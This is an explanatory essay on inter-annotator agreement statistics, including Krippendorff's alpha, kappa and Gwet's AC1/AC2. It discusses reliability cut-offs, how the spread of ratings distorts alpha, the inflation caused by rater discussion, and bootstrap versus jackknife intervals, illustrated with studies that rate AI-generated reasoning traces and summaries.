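The psychologist Jacob Cohen wrote in the 1960 paper that introduced his kappa that merely knowing agreement is beyond chance is "trivial", because people usually expect much more than that from a psychological measurement. Krippendorff likewise held that we measure reliability to make sure annotators do not stray too far from perfect agreement. A significance test shows only that they agree more than would be expected by chance.

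Artstein and Poesio imagine a study that has established a kappa of 0.78 ± 0.05, and ask whether this is good or bad. They write that deciding what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose is "still little more than a black art".

### From alpha to the size of the error

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, tried to make that decision less arbitrary by working out how much error went with each value of alpha in one task. Three experts watched a video of a person moving rubber blocks from one side of a box to the other, and recorded when the person grasped and released the blocks. This produced 300 time measurements, and the average of the three experts' measurements became the reference.

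The researchers then simulated annotators by adding errors to the reference. Each simulated annotator had a constant bias of zero to six video frames and random errors with a standard deviation of zero to six frames, which made 49 combinations. They ran each combination 100 times, for 4,900 sets of measurements. They compared every set with the reference using alpha and the percentage error in the total time for the fastest part of the task, which was the result they cared about.

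All 4,900 alphas were above 0.85, so the usual cut-off of 0.8 would not have rejected any simulated annotator, yet some of the totals were off by as much as 39%. Beckler and colleagues call that cut-off "egregiously permissive" for their task and chose 0.985 instead, which kept the error to 12% or less. When five newly trained people timed the same video, all had alphas above 0.9, but the stricter cut-off excluded one whose error was relatively high.

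The figure of 0.985 does not apply to coherence ratings, but researchers could use the same method for them. They would first decide which result to report and how much error to allow in it. They would then simulate annotators who make various kinds of error and find the lowest alpha that keeps the result within that limit. The cut-off depends on which result they choose. In the block-moving task, random slips lowered alpha but mostly cancelled out in the total, so nearly all of the error in the total came from constant bias. A study of individual movements would have needed a different cut-off.

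For reasoning traces, a simple calculation can replace the simulation. Suppose annotators score coherence from 0 to 100, the scores the traces deserve have a standard deviation of 20, and errors are random and follow a bell curve. A developer has one annotator score each trace and keeps those that score at least 70. How often will a trace that deserves an 80 be thrown out?

| Interval alpha | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of throwing out a trace that deserves 80 |
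|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 14.1 points | 24% |
| 0.7 | 13.1 points | 22% |
| 0.8 | 10 points | 16% |
| 0.9 | 6.7 points | 7% |

If the developer can accept losing 10% of such traces, the cut-off is 0.87. If the developer only wants to know the average coherence of several hundred traces, a much lower alpha would be enough, because random errors will largely cancel out.

Calculations like these depend on correctly guessing what kinds of error the annotators make. Beckler and colleagues also measured agreement with a reference, while most studies of reasoning traces measure agreement among annotators, which can still give an alpha of 1 if all the annotators rate ten points too high.

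### Replication instead of a cut-off

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) propose a different solution, collecting the ratings twice. They consider fixed cut-offs too strict for subjective tasks. When people judge how toxic online comments are, for example, reliability is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. They say the Landis and Koch scale in particular has led many makers of widely used datasets to stop reporting reliability.

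In a replication, people rate the same items again with one thing changed, such as the annotators or their instructions. Wong and colleagues used this method with four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest labelled the same videos on the same platform. The table gives the reliability within each city for four of the labels, measured with a generalised version of Cohen's kappa.

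| Label | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Contentment | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.228 |
| Awe | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.117 |
| Contemplation | 0.051 | 0.745 | 0.120 |

A team that worked only in Kuala Lumpur would have reported an alpha of 0.745 for contemplation, above the 0.667 cut-off. The results from the other two cities show that this value depended on who the annotators were.

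Wong and colleagues also measure agreement between groups, because two groups can each have high internal agreement and still disagree with each other. Their coefficient has the same form as alpha, but each pair it compares has one rating from each group. Annotators within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur applied the label "contentment" to faces fairly consistently, but agreement between the two cities was −0.034, which is effectively zero.

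For awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was also low, at 0.082. But annotators within each city hardly agreed about awe either, so it could not have been much higher. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide agreement across groups by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities within groups:

$$\frac{0.082}{\sqrt{0.121 \times 0.117}} \approx 0.69$$

The two cities therefore saw awe in much the same videos on average, even though individual annotators were very inconsistent.

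A study of reasoning traces could use this method on a small scale by having a second group of annotators, whom the researchers have particular reason to trust, rate a random subset of the traces. If the original annotators agreed with each other far more than the trusted ones did, they may have copied from one another or followed instructions that were too simple. If they agreed far less, the instructions may have been vague or some of the annotators may have been poorly qualified.

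Replication is a better check than describing a value with an adjective, because it compares ratings of the same items. But someone still has to judge whether the agreement is high enough. Wong and colleagues call the 0.69 for awe "decent", and that coefficient has no agreed cut-off either.

### One cut-off for everyone, or one for each study

A common cut-off lets readers judge different studies by the same standard, which is the comparability Carletta wanted. It is also meant to stop researchers from choosing a threshold after they have seen their results, but at present it does this badly because there are several conventions to choose from. For example, a team with an alpha of 0.65 has missed Krippendorff's lower limit but can still cite Landis and Koch and call its agreement substantial.

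Alpha values are also less comparable than they seem, because the difference function can affect them more than the annotators do. In one of Artstein and Poesio's experiments, people marked the stretch of a conversation that a word such as "that" referred to. For the same annotations, alpha for where the stretch began was 0.998 when the researchers measured positions from the start of the conversation and 0.167 when they measured from the word itself. Artstein and Poesio conclude that the traditional rules of thumb do not work for coefficients that give credit for near misses, which include ordinal and interval alpha.

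Beckler and colleagues point out that too low a cut-off leads people to trust unreliable data, while too high a cut-off makes them discard valid findings. The harm from each mistake differs from one study to another, which is the argument for choosing the cut-off study by study. Artstein and Poesio recommend 0.8 if there has to be a threshold, and report that in their experience only values above 0.8 ensured annotations of reasonable quality. But they doubt that one number suits every purpose, since some useful collections of annotated conversation and text have reached only about 0.7. They would rather not make publication depend on a threshold, and ask researchers to describe how they collected the ratings and to show which categories the annotators confused.

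The two positions are compatible if 0.8 is the default and researchers who want to accept a lower value say so before they collect any ratings, with a reason based on the errors they can tolerate. This keeps them from lowering the cut-off afterwards but still allows for studies in which 0.7 is enough. Without such a reason, the sources that authors usually cite for accepting 0.7 offer little support for it.

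## How the spread of ratings changes alpha

The same annotators, making the same errors, can get an alpha of 0.40 on one set of reasoning traces and 0.85 on another, because alpha measures disagreement relative to the spread of ratings across the whole set. If the traces are all about equally good, any two ratings in the set will be close, so even small disagreements lower alpha substantially. The same disagreements lower it much less if the traces range from nonsense to excellent work.

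### Expected disagreement is twice the variance

The interval function makes this easiest to see. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two ratings drawn at random from the whole set, and $m$ is the average of all the ratings. Then

$$(x-y)^2 = (x-m)^2 + (y-m)^2 - 2(x-m)(y-m)$$

Over many random pairs, $(x-m)^2$ averages out to the variance of the ratings, and so does $(y-m)^2$. The last term averages out to zero, because whether $x$ is above average has no bearing on whether $y$ is. (Alpha never pairs a rating with itself, which only means that the variance $s^2$ has $n-1$ in its denominator instead of $n$.) So

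$$D_e = 2s^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{2s^2}$$

Artstein and Poesio derive alpha from the analysis of variance. They show that, under the interval function, the observed disagreement is twice the average variance within an item and the expected disagreement is twice the variance of all the ratings. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, the 40 ratings have a variance of 1.436 and an expected disagreement of 2.872 under that function.

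Suppose 30% of the pairs of ratings of the same trace differ by one point and the rest match. The observed disagreement is then 0.3, and alpha depends on how widely the annotators spread their ratings across the scale.

| Rating distribution | Variance | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 4s and half 5s | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A quarter 3s, half 4s and a quarter 5s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
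| From 1 to 5: 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6% | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |

By the usual cut-offs, the ratings in the top row are unreliable, those in the middle row allow tentative conclusions, and those in the bottom row are reliable. Yet in every row, two annotators have a 70% chance of giving a trace the same score. Researchers could move from the top row to the middle one by adding an equal number of traces from a weaker model, half rated 3 and half rated 4. Pooling datasets of different difficulty raises alpha in the same way.

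Two papers can both report an alpha of 0.7 even though the annotators in one disagreed four times as often as those in the other. At that alpha, the observed disagreement is $0.6s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If no two ratings of a trace are more than a point apart, 15% of pairs differ when $s$ is 0.5 and 60% differ when $s$ is 1.

If a paper gives the standard deviation $s$ of its individual ratings, a reader can remove the effect of spread by computing the observed disagreement, $D_o = 2(1-\alpha)s^2$. Suppose one study reports an alpha of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and another reports an alpha of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Their observed disagreements are 0.86 and 0.58, so the annotators in the second study gave closer ratings despite their lower alpha.

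Ordinal alpha responds to spread in a similar way because it amounts to interval alpha computed on the ratings' ranks rather than their scores. The ranks change whenever the distribution does, so the results are not identical to those for interval alpha. For the three distributions in the table, ordinal alpha would be 0.40, 0.70 and roughly 0.83.

Krippendorff's example shows how much a few items can affect alpha. All the annotators who rated item 7 gave it a 4, and all who rated item 10 gave it a 5. Leaving out those two good traces would remove no disagreements, but it would lower interval alpha from 0.85 to 0.63 and ordinal alpha from 0.82 to 0.68. A small part of the drop comes from losing two items with perfect agreement, but most of it occurs because the remaining ratings are nearly all between 1 and 3.

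Better language models can also lower alpha by concentrating ratings at the top of the scale. If a team repeats an old study with a better model and nearly every trace now earns a 4 or a 5, it should expect a lower alpha even if its annotators are just as careful.

### When one label is rare

Some studies ask a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether a trace contains an error. Spread then depends on how common each answer is. Artstein and Poesio consider two annotators who use the rarer label equally often. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both annotators give the rarer label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share that only the first gives it. The share that only the second gives it is also $\varepsilon$.

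| | Second annotator: common label | Second annotator: rare label |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: common label | $1-\delta-2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| First annotator: rare label | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ |

The annotators agree on $1-2\varepsilon$ of the items, and the rare label makes up $\delta+\varepsilon$ of the ratings. After correcting for chance,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

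The first fraction measures how often one annotator uses the rare label when the other does. The second fraction is small if the label is rare and disagreements are few. Alpha is then close to the agreement on the rare label alone, and the many items on which both annotators chose the common label hardly affect it.

Overall agreement is 90% in every row of the next table. The last column shows the overall agreement needed for an alpha of 0.7.

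| Rare label's share of ratings | Agreement on the rare label | Alpha | Agreement needed for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 85.0% |
| 20% | 75% | 0.69 | 90.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.44 | 94.6% |
| 5% | 0% | −0.05 | 97.2% |

In the bottom row, the annotators agree on nine traces in ten but never agree that a particular trace contains an error.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, give a toy example in which alpha changes even more. Six items have three ratings each, and every rating is a 0 or a 1. Four items get only 1s, one gets only 0s, and one gets two 1s and a 0. Nominal alpha is 0.70. Changing one 0 to a 1 on the item with only 0s lowers alpha to 0.24, and changing a second 0 on that item lowers it to −0.06. Percentage agreement falls from 94.4% to 88.9% after the first change and stays at 88.9% after the second.

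The example slightly exaggerates the effect of spread, because its "percentage agreement" is the share of ratings that match the majority on their item. Alpha is calculated from pairs of ratings, and agreement between pairs falls further, from 89% to 78%. That increase in disagreement alone would have lowered alpha from 0.70 to 0.39. The narrower spread accounts for the rest of the first drop and all of the second.

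Elangovan and colleagues also ask whether it should matter much if annotators disagree about whether a strong model's rare bad output deserves a 1 or a 2, when the model usually earns a 4. The ordinal function already gives this disagreement very little weight, but it does not help when annotators disagree about which outputs are bad.

### Is it a defect?

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called it a paradox that two people can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. The same thing happens with alpha. Several critics have since blamed the way these coefficients define chance agreement.

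*Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) summarises the objection by Gwet, the statistician who proposed fixed weights for alpha. Kappa-like coefficients estimate chance agreement from all the ratings. Gwet considers this unacceptable because it treats every rating as if the annotator had assigned it at random, when most annotators know the answer most of the time. Xinshu Zhao and colleagues similarly argued in 2013 that kappa and alpha assume annotators set a quota for each category and fill the quotas at random, which honest annotators don't do.

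Krippendorff responds that reliable ratings must distinguish between items, and that people who have seen only one kind of item have not shown that they can do this. A bathroom scale stuck at 150 pounds gives perfectly consistent readings, so testing whether it works requires putting different weights on it.

Artstein and Poesio agree that the low values are justified. In their calculation, 95% of items belong under one label, and two annotators each assign that label to 95% of items without looking at them. Both will choose it for about 90% of the items, and it will be correct for 95% of those, so both annotators are right about at least 85.7% of the items. Because indiscriminate labelling produces high agreement and high accuracy on such data, neither can show that the annotators did their job, but agreement on the rare label can.

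Another reply, which Moons and Vandervieren attribute to Kraemer and colleagues, is that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the people or things being measured are very similar. For example, an arithmetic exam that separates ten-year-olds well will separate mathematics professors badly, but that doesn't mean the formula for reliability is wrong.

The critics are right that annotators rarely guess, but interval alpha does not assume that they do. It can be read as the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between items, and the derivation of $D_e = 2s^2$ does not involve guessing. On that reading, a low alpha on similar traces correctly reflects how poorly the ratings distinguish those traces, but it is a poor measure of how careful the annotators were. The third premise depends on alpha measuring care, so it fails even if Krippendorff is right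 about everything else.

### What AC1 and AC2 assume about chance

Gwet's alternatives to alpha are AC1, for unordered labels, and AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses. Both correct for chance with the same formula as kappa, but define chance agreement, $A_e$, differently. If the form offers $q$ categories and $\pi_k$ is the share of ratings in category $k$, then for AC1

$$A_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

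Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on some items, and that a guess is equally likely to land on any of the $q$ categories. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the categories. Gwet assumes no guessing if every rating falls in one category, and that guessing could affect every item if the categories are equally common.

With two labels, AC1's chance agreement is approximately one minus alpha's. When the rare label makes up 10% of the ratings, chance agreement is about 82% for alpha and 18% for AC1. As the rare label's share falls from 50% to 20% to 10%, the annotators who agree on 90% of items therefore get a higher AC1 (0.80, 0.85, 0.88) but a lower alpha (0.80, 0.69, 0.44).

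This makes AC1 much steadier than alpha on lopsided data, but it relies on a doubtful inference. An annotator who gives almost every trace the same label may be very sure of each one or may not be reading them, and AC1 is always calculated as if the annotator were sure. The two annotators who each give the common label to 95% of items without reading them would get an alpha of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

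AC2 can overstate reliability even more on a rating scale. Its most common weights penalise the squared difference between scores, so on a five-point scale, two ratings one point apart get 94% of the credit for an exact match. If two annotators each independently gave a 5 to a random 90% of traces and a 4 to the rest, their AC2 would be about 0.99.

A smaller problem is that researchers can raise AC1 by adding categories that nobody will use. Artstein and Poesio make this objection to an older coefficient, S, which is more sensitive to unused categories. In the case with 90% agreement and a 10% label, AC1 would rise from 0.88 to 0.90 if the form listed three more options and the annotators ignored them.

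### Legal summaries

A recent legal study shows how far the coefficients can diverge. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal questions and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored 28 of these from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including the summary's form, which covered coherence, readability and legal terminology.

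The experts gave the same score for form to 78.6% of the summaries and were never more than a point apart. But weighted kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than chance, and AC2 was 0.98. The paper calls this a textbook case of the kappa paradox and relies on AC2.

The published averages, 4.86 for one expert and 4.93 for the other, are enough to reconstruct the scores:

| | Second expert: 5 | Second expert: 4 |
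|---|---|---|
| First expert: 5 | 22 | 2 |
| First expert: 4 | 4 | 0 |

One expert gave a 4 to four summaries, and the other gave a 4 to two different ones. All their other ratings were perfect scores, so they agreed only on perfect scores. If each expert had assigned the same number of 4s at random, AC2 would have averaged 0.985, and the actual value was 0.984. AC2 therefore offers no evidence that the experts could tell a well-written summary from a slightly worse one.

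The negative kappa isn't evidence that the experts couldn't rank the summaries, either. They gave so few 4s that random scoring would produce only 0.3 shared 4s on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The study supports the claim that both experts thought nearly all the summaries were very well written, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could rank them.

AC2 was at least 0.93 for all nine qualities in the study, so it also barely distinguished them. It was lower for whether the legal question was worded at the right level of generality (0.93) than for the form of the summary (0.98). Yet weighted kappa was 0.48 for generality, where the experts used more of the scale and their scores tended to rise and fall together. For the outcome of the case, both experts gave a 5 every time, so AC2 was 1.00 and kappa was undefined because the scores did not vary.

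### Fact-checking justifications

In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, two annotators scored the evidence that three language models extracted from fact-checking articles and the justifications the models wrote from it. The paper reports how many points apart the annotators were as well as two agreement coefficients, which makes the low alphas mentioned earlier easier to interpret.

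| Text and quality | Interval alpha | AC2 | Average difference (0–10 scale) | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: correctness | 0.073 | 0.734 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Evidence: coherence | 0.248 | 0.877 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Evidence: completeness | 0.138 | 0.653 | 1.30 | 46% |
| Justification: correctness | 0.419 | 0.764 | 0.73 | 76% |
| Justification: coherence | −0.043 | 0.822 | 0.46 | 92% |
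| Justification: completeness | 0.108 | 0.733 | 1.32 | 56% |

The two rows for correctness show the effect of spread most clearly. The annotators differed by almost the same amount on the evidence and the justifications, but alpha was 0.07 for the evidence and 0.42 for the justifications. If the squared differences were also about the same, the justification scores had about 1.6 times as much variance as the evidence scores.

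The figures in the table and the formula $D_e = 2s^2$ imply that scores for the coherence of the justifications had a standard deviation of at most about 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 10, although the instructions told annotators to use the full range. The paper attributes its low alphas more to the narrow range of scores than to serious disagreement. This explanation is convincing for coherence but less so for completeness, where the annotators differed by more than a point on about half of the claims.

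The spread is narrow partly because the researchers averaged each annotator's scores for the three models before computing alpha, so each item was a claim rather than an individual text. This removed the differences between the models from the spread, although comparing the models was one purpose of the ratings. Alpha might have been higher on the individual texts, since the annotators' scores consistently put one model first.

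### Picture stories

A research team can also raise alpha by changing which items it includes. In *LogiStory*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to rate picture sequences that different AI methods had generated from the same stories. One rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was for readability, meaning how clearly a viewer could follow the story from the pictures alone. Alpha for readability was 0.70 across eight methods and rose to 0.84 when the researchers recalculated it for four methods they considered representative. For visual appeal, it rose from 0.60 to 0.86.

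The raters, the instructions and the ratings were the same in both calculations, but alpha for readability was near the bottom of Krippendorff's tentative range in the first and above the 0.8 cut-off in the second. Meng and colleagues nevertheless take the higher values as confirmation that the ratings are reliable, particularly when the methods are more diverse.

The rise in alpha from 0.70 to 0.84 seems more likely to have come from people disagreeing less about the four chosen methods than from greater diversity among those methods. For spread alone to explain the rise, the variance of the ratings would have to nearly double, and the average scores do not support that. The standard deviation of the methods' average readability scores is 0.73 for all the methods in the paper's main results and 0.74 for the chosen four. For visual appeal, it is 0.82 for all the methods and 0.62 for the four,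 so those averages were closer together in the subset with the higher alpha. Differences between stories could still have added some spread. Changing the items can change alpha for reasons other than spread, so a reader needs the variance of the ratings to tell whether spread is the cause.

### Testing annotators on flawed traces

When alpha is low and nearly all the ratings are high, researchers can check whether the annotators were careless or the traces were just similar. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting percentage agreement and looking at agreement item by item. Researchers can also report the average difference between annotators in scale points and the standard deviation of the ratings, which together show whether the low alpha comes from large disagreements or from ratings that barely vary. For a yes-or-no question, they can report agreement on each label separately, as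 Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed.

If annotators never saw a bad trace, none of these figures can show how they would rate one. Researchers can test this by mixing in traces with known flaws, such as a missing step or a false premise, and checking whether every annotator marks them down.

However, they should leave the planted traces out of the main alpha. In the set with half 4s and half 5s, where alpha was 0.40, replacing 10% of the traces with gibberish that everyone rated 1 would raise alpha to about 0.90, although the annotators would be no better at telling a 4 from a 5. The planted flaws also have to be about as subtle as the ones the study is meant to detect, because annotators who can spot gibberish may still miss an invalid inference in a fluent trace.

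## Independent annotators, enough items, and separate datasets

An alpha of 0.7 describes agreement among the study's annotators on the traces they rated. The fourth premise extends this result to other annotators and traces. That requires a study that others could repeat, enough traces that chance has little effect on alpha, and a separate alpha for each dataset when datasets differ in average quality. Combining such datasets can raise alpha from 0.5 to 0.76 without any improvement in the ratings.

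### Krippendorff's conditions

Artstein and Poesio summarise what Krippendorff requires of ratings before anyone uses them to measure reproducibility:

- The instructions are written down, complete and fixed in advance.
- The researchers state how they chose the annotators, so that others can recruit similar people.
- The annotators work separately.

Krippendorff also recommends at least three annotators. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the items should be independent of each other and randomly sampled from the material in question. They also say that the annotators should be "common enough to be found elsewhere".

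Several common practices break these conditions. If researchers add rules whenever a difficult trace turns up, the last ratings follow different instructions from the first. Long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, while a stranger with the same instructions might disagree with them. The same problem arises when authors rate the material themselves, as two did in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

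The AgentAuditor study comes closer to the ideal, but its experts rated four texts about each case, so the 400 texts were not independent. An expert who misunderstood a case could have misjudged all four texts about it.

The sample also limits which traces the result applies to. Artstein and Poesio note that every domain has its own complications, so a sample needs enough examples from each domain where researchers will use the instructions. An alpha for traces about school arithmetic is weak evidence of how well annotators would agree on traces about interpreting a contract.

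Artstein and Poesio doubt that all of Krippendorff's recommendations suit computational linguistics, where people often label text to train a model. The recommendations come from content analysis, where researchers treat the coded texts as the result of an experiment that others should be able to repeat. A paper that uses ratings to show that one system reasons better than another also reports a result that others should be able to repeat.

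### What happens when annotators discuss their scores

Discussion between annotators violates the requirement that they work independently, and it can raise alpha a great deal. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024), three master's students rated 13 summaries of customer reviews for each of 32 products. Attri and colleagues later used a similar design with 14 summaries for each of 50 products. In both studies, annotators rated seven qualities of each summary from 1 to 5, in two rounds.

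| Quality | Siledar and colleagues, round 1 | Round 2 | Attri and colleagues, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness to the sources | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Coverage of the main points | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of sentiment | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
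| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

In the second round, the three raters discussed each summary on which any two of them had differed by two points or more, until all three scores were within one point of each other. The researchers then computed alpha again from the resulting scores, not from a fresh set of ratings.

This rule raises alpha whether or not the raters have learned anything. Three whole-number scores within one point of each other use at most two neighbouring values, so at most two of the three pairs differ, and only by one point. The observed disagreement therefore cannot exceed 2/3. If the final scores have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disagreement is 2, and interval alpha is at least

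$$1 - \frac{2/3}{2} = 0.667$$

Any three annotators who follow the rule and end up with that spread of scores will reach the lower cut-off for alpha, even if their original scores were random.

Attri and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that their evaluation method is robust, and credit comprehensive guidelines for the 0.16 improvement in relevance. They don't credit guidelines for the larger gains in specificity (0.23) and consistency of sentiment (0.20). The second round they describe consists of discussion, and negotiation explains all three gains.

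Both teams took the two-round design from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of rated news summaries. Its three experts reached an alpha of only 0.41 in the first round. In the second, they rechecked scores that were more than two points from a colleague's, and could see what the others had given. Alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the second round could pull scores towards the first-round average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

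Discussion can make the scores more accurate, since an annotator who overlooked a missing step will probably correct the score once a colleague points it out. But the second-round alpha, calculated after discussion, mostly measures how thoroughly the group resolved its differences. The first-round values of 0.50 and 0.70 are better evidence of how closely other raters would agree when using the same instructions.

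In *OpinSummEval*, Shen and Wan (2023) had two annotators independently rate summaries of customer reviews, then averaged their scores. Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.91 for the four qualities rated, so annotators can agree closely without negotiating their scores.

A study of reasoning traces could use discussion to improve the instructions and still measure agreement fairly. The annotators would discuss a practice set, the researchers would revise and then freeze the instructions, and the annotators would rate new traces separately. If alpha is 0.86 on the new traces, the instructions have improved. If it falls back to 0.70, the earlier rise came from negotiation. Using new annotators would make the test stricter, because people who took part in the discussion may remember agreements that were not written into the instructions.

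Some researchers will still want to use the scores reached after discussion in their results. To measure the reliability of those scores, they would need a second panel to rate and discuss the same traces without contact with the first. They could then compare the two panels' final scores.

### How the bootstrap works

Even a well-designed study rates only a sample of traces. The usual way to estimate how much alpha depends on that sample is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, gives an algorithm that works on pairs of ratings. Applied to Hayes and Krippendorff's 40 newspaper articles, it has four steps:

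1. List every pair of ratings that two observers gave the same article, with the squared difference between them. There are 239 pairs.
2. Draw 239 pairs at random from the list, returning each pair before drawing the next. Some pairs will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Compute a new observed disagreement from the drawn pairs, with weights that allow for the number of ratings per article. Divide it by the original expected disagreement and subtract the result from 1 to get a new alpha.
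4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the new alphas form the confidence interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples and got an interval of 0.708 to 0.808 around their ordinal alpha of 0.76. The share of resampled alphas below a cut-off estimates the probability that the true alpha is below it. That probability was 0.947 for a cut-off of 0.80 and 0.0125 for 0.70, so the ratings almost certainly meet the 0.70 cut-off and probably miss the 0.80 one.

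Krippendorff (2016), in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation*, announced a correction to the algorithm, which had given odd results with very sparse data. Intervals computed before the correction may need recomputing for studies with few ratings per item. The method also gives no interval when agreement is perfect, so three annotators who agree completely on five traces get an alpha of 1 with nothing to show how little evidence supports it.

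### Resampling pairs makes the interval too narrow

The 239 comparisons are not separate pieces of evidence, although drawing pairs treats them that way. Four ratings of one article produce six pairs, and each rating belongs to three of them, so one observer's misreading affects three pairs at once. Disagreements also cluster in the harder articles. Resampling whole articles more closely imitates drawing a new random sample, which would contain different articles.

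A second problem is that Krippendorff holds the expected disagreement fixed. He does this because it is generally more stable than the observed disagreement. But a new sample of articles could include fewer extreme ones, and then the ratings would be less spread out.

Hayes and Krippendorff published all their ratings, so we can estimate the size of both effects. The intervals below are approximate and use the interval version of alpha, which is 0.757 for these data.

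| What changes from sample to sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Whole articles, with expected disagreement fixed | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Whole articles, with expected disagreement recomputed | 0.66 to 0.85 |

The last interval is almost twice as wide as the first. With it, the estimated probability that the true alpha is below 0.70 rises from about 1% to about 12%. So resampling pairs makes the interval too narrow here.

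In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) tested a bootstrap that resamples whole items but keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Hughes simulated sets of 64 ratings with known alphas and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value. It did so about 95% of the time when alpha was low, but far less often when alpha was high. Recomputing the expected disagreement helped, though not enough. With so few items, each new sample contains many duplicates and therefore varies less than real data would.

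Hughes's solution is the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes. In the simulations, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The table shows both methods for Krippendorff's 12 items, using nominal alpha.

| Method | All items | Without item 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.743 (0.459 to 1.000) | 0.857 (0.679 to 1.000) |
| Jackknife | 0.756 (0.228 to 0.951) | 0.866 (0.370 to 0.981) |

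The central estimates differ slightly because Hughes combined the jackknife with a less biased formula for alpha. With either method, the interval for all the items runs from well below 0.667 to well above 0.8, so twelve items are too few to tell poor reliability from excellent.

The choice of method matters much less in large studies. For a year of daily readings from seven air-quality monitors, Hughes got 0.841 to 0.875 with the bootstrap and 0.835 to 0.880 with the jackknife.

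Each of these methods either keeps the same annotators in every sample or does not account for who they were, so the intervals show how alpha might vary with different traces but not with different annotators.

### An alpha of 0.69 in ProactBench

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. To check the scores from an automated judge, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues had 17 people recruited online rate 60 model responses as pass, partial or fail, for a total of 258 ratings. The ordinal alpha was 0.69, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.76 calculated by resampling whole items.

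Harfi and colleagues call this substantial reliability. The interval excludes 0.8 but includes 0.667, Krippendorff's lower cut-off, so the true value could be above or below it.

The choice of responses also affects what the value means. The sample contained nearly equal numbers of responses that the automated judge had passed, partly passed and failed. This gives the annotators examples of every score, as Krippendorff recommends, but it is not a random sample of the benchmark. On the hardest type of item, 14 of the 16 models tested passed less than 20% of the time. A random sample of those responses would contain mostly failures, so the scores would be distributed differently and alpha could change.

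They also excluded one annotator who hardly agreed with the automated judge. They had set the exclusion rule in advance, so they could not choose whom to drop after seeing the effect on alpha. But the rule favours people who rate as the judge does, and such people are likely to agree with each other too. This may raise alpha, though probably only slightly with one exclusion. A team repeating the study would need to apply the same rule.

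### How many traces are enough

Under the simple model in which each rating is the sum of an average, an item effect and a random error, there is a formula for the uncertainty of interval alpha. With $n$ traces, $k$ annotators who each rate all of them, and effects and errors that follow a bell curve, the standard error is approximately

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\alpha\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)(n-1)}}$$

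For three annotators and an alpha of 0.70, this gives the following intervals:

| Traces | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 600 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

A team that observes an alpha of 0.70 therefore needs about 600 traces before the whole interval is above 0.667. Many studies of reasoning traces use fewer. A team that observes 0.80 needs far fewer traces because 0.80 is further from the cut-off.

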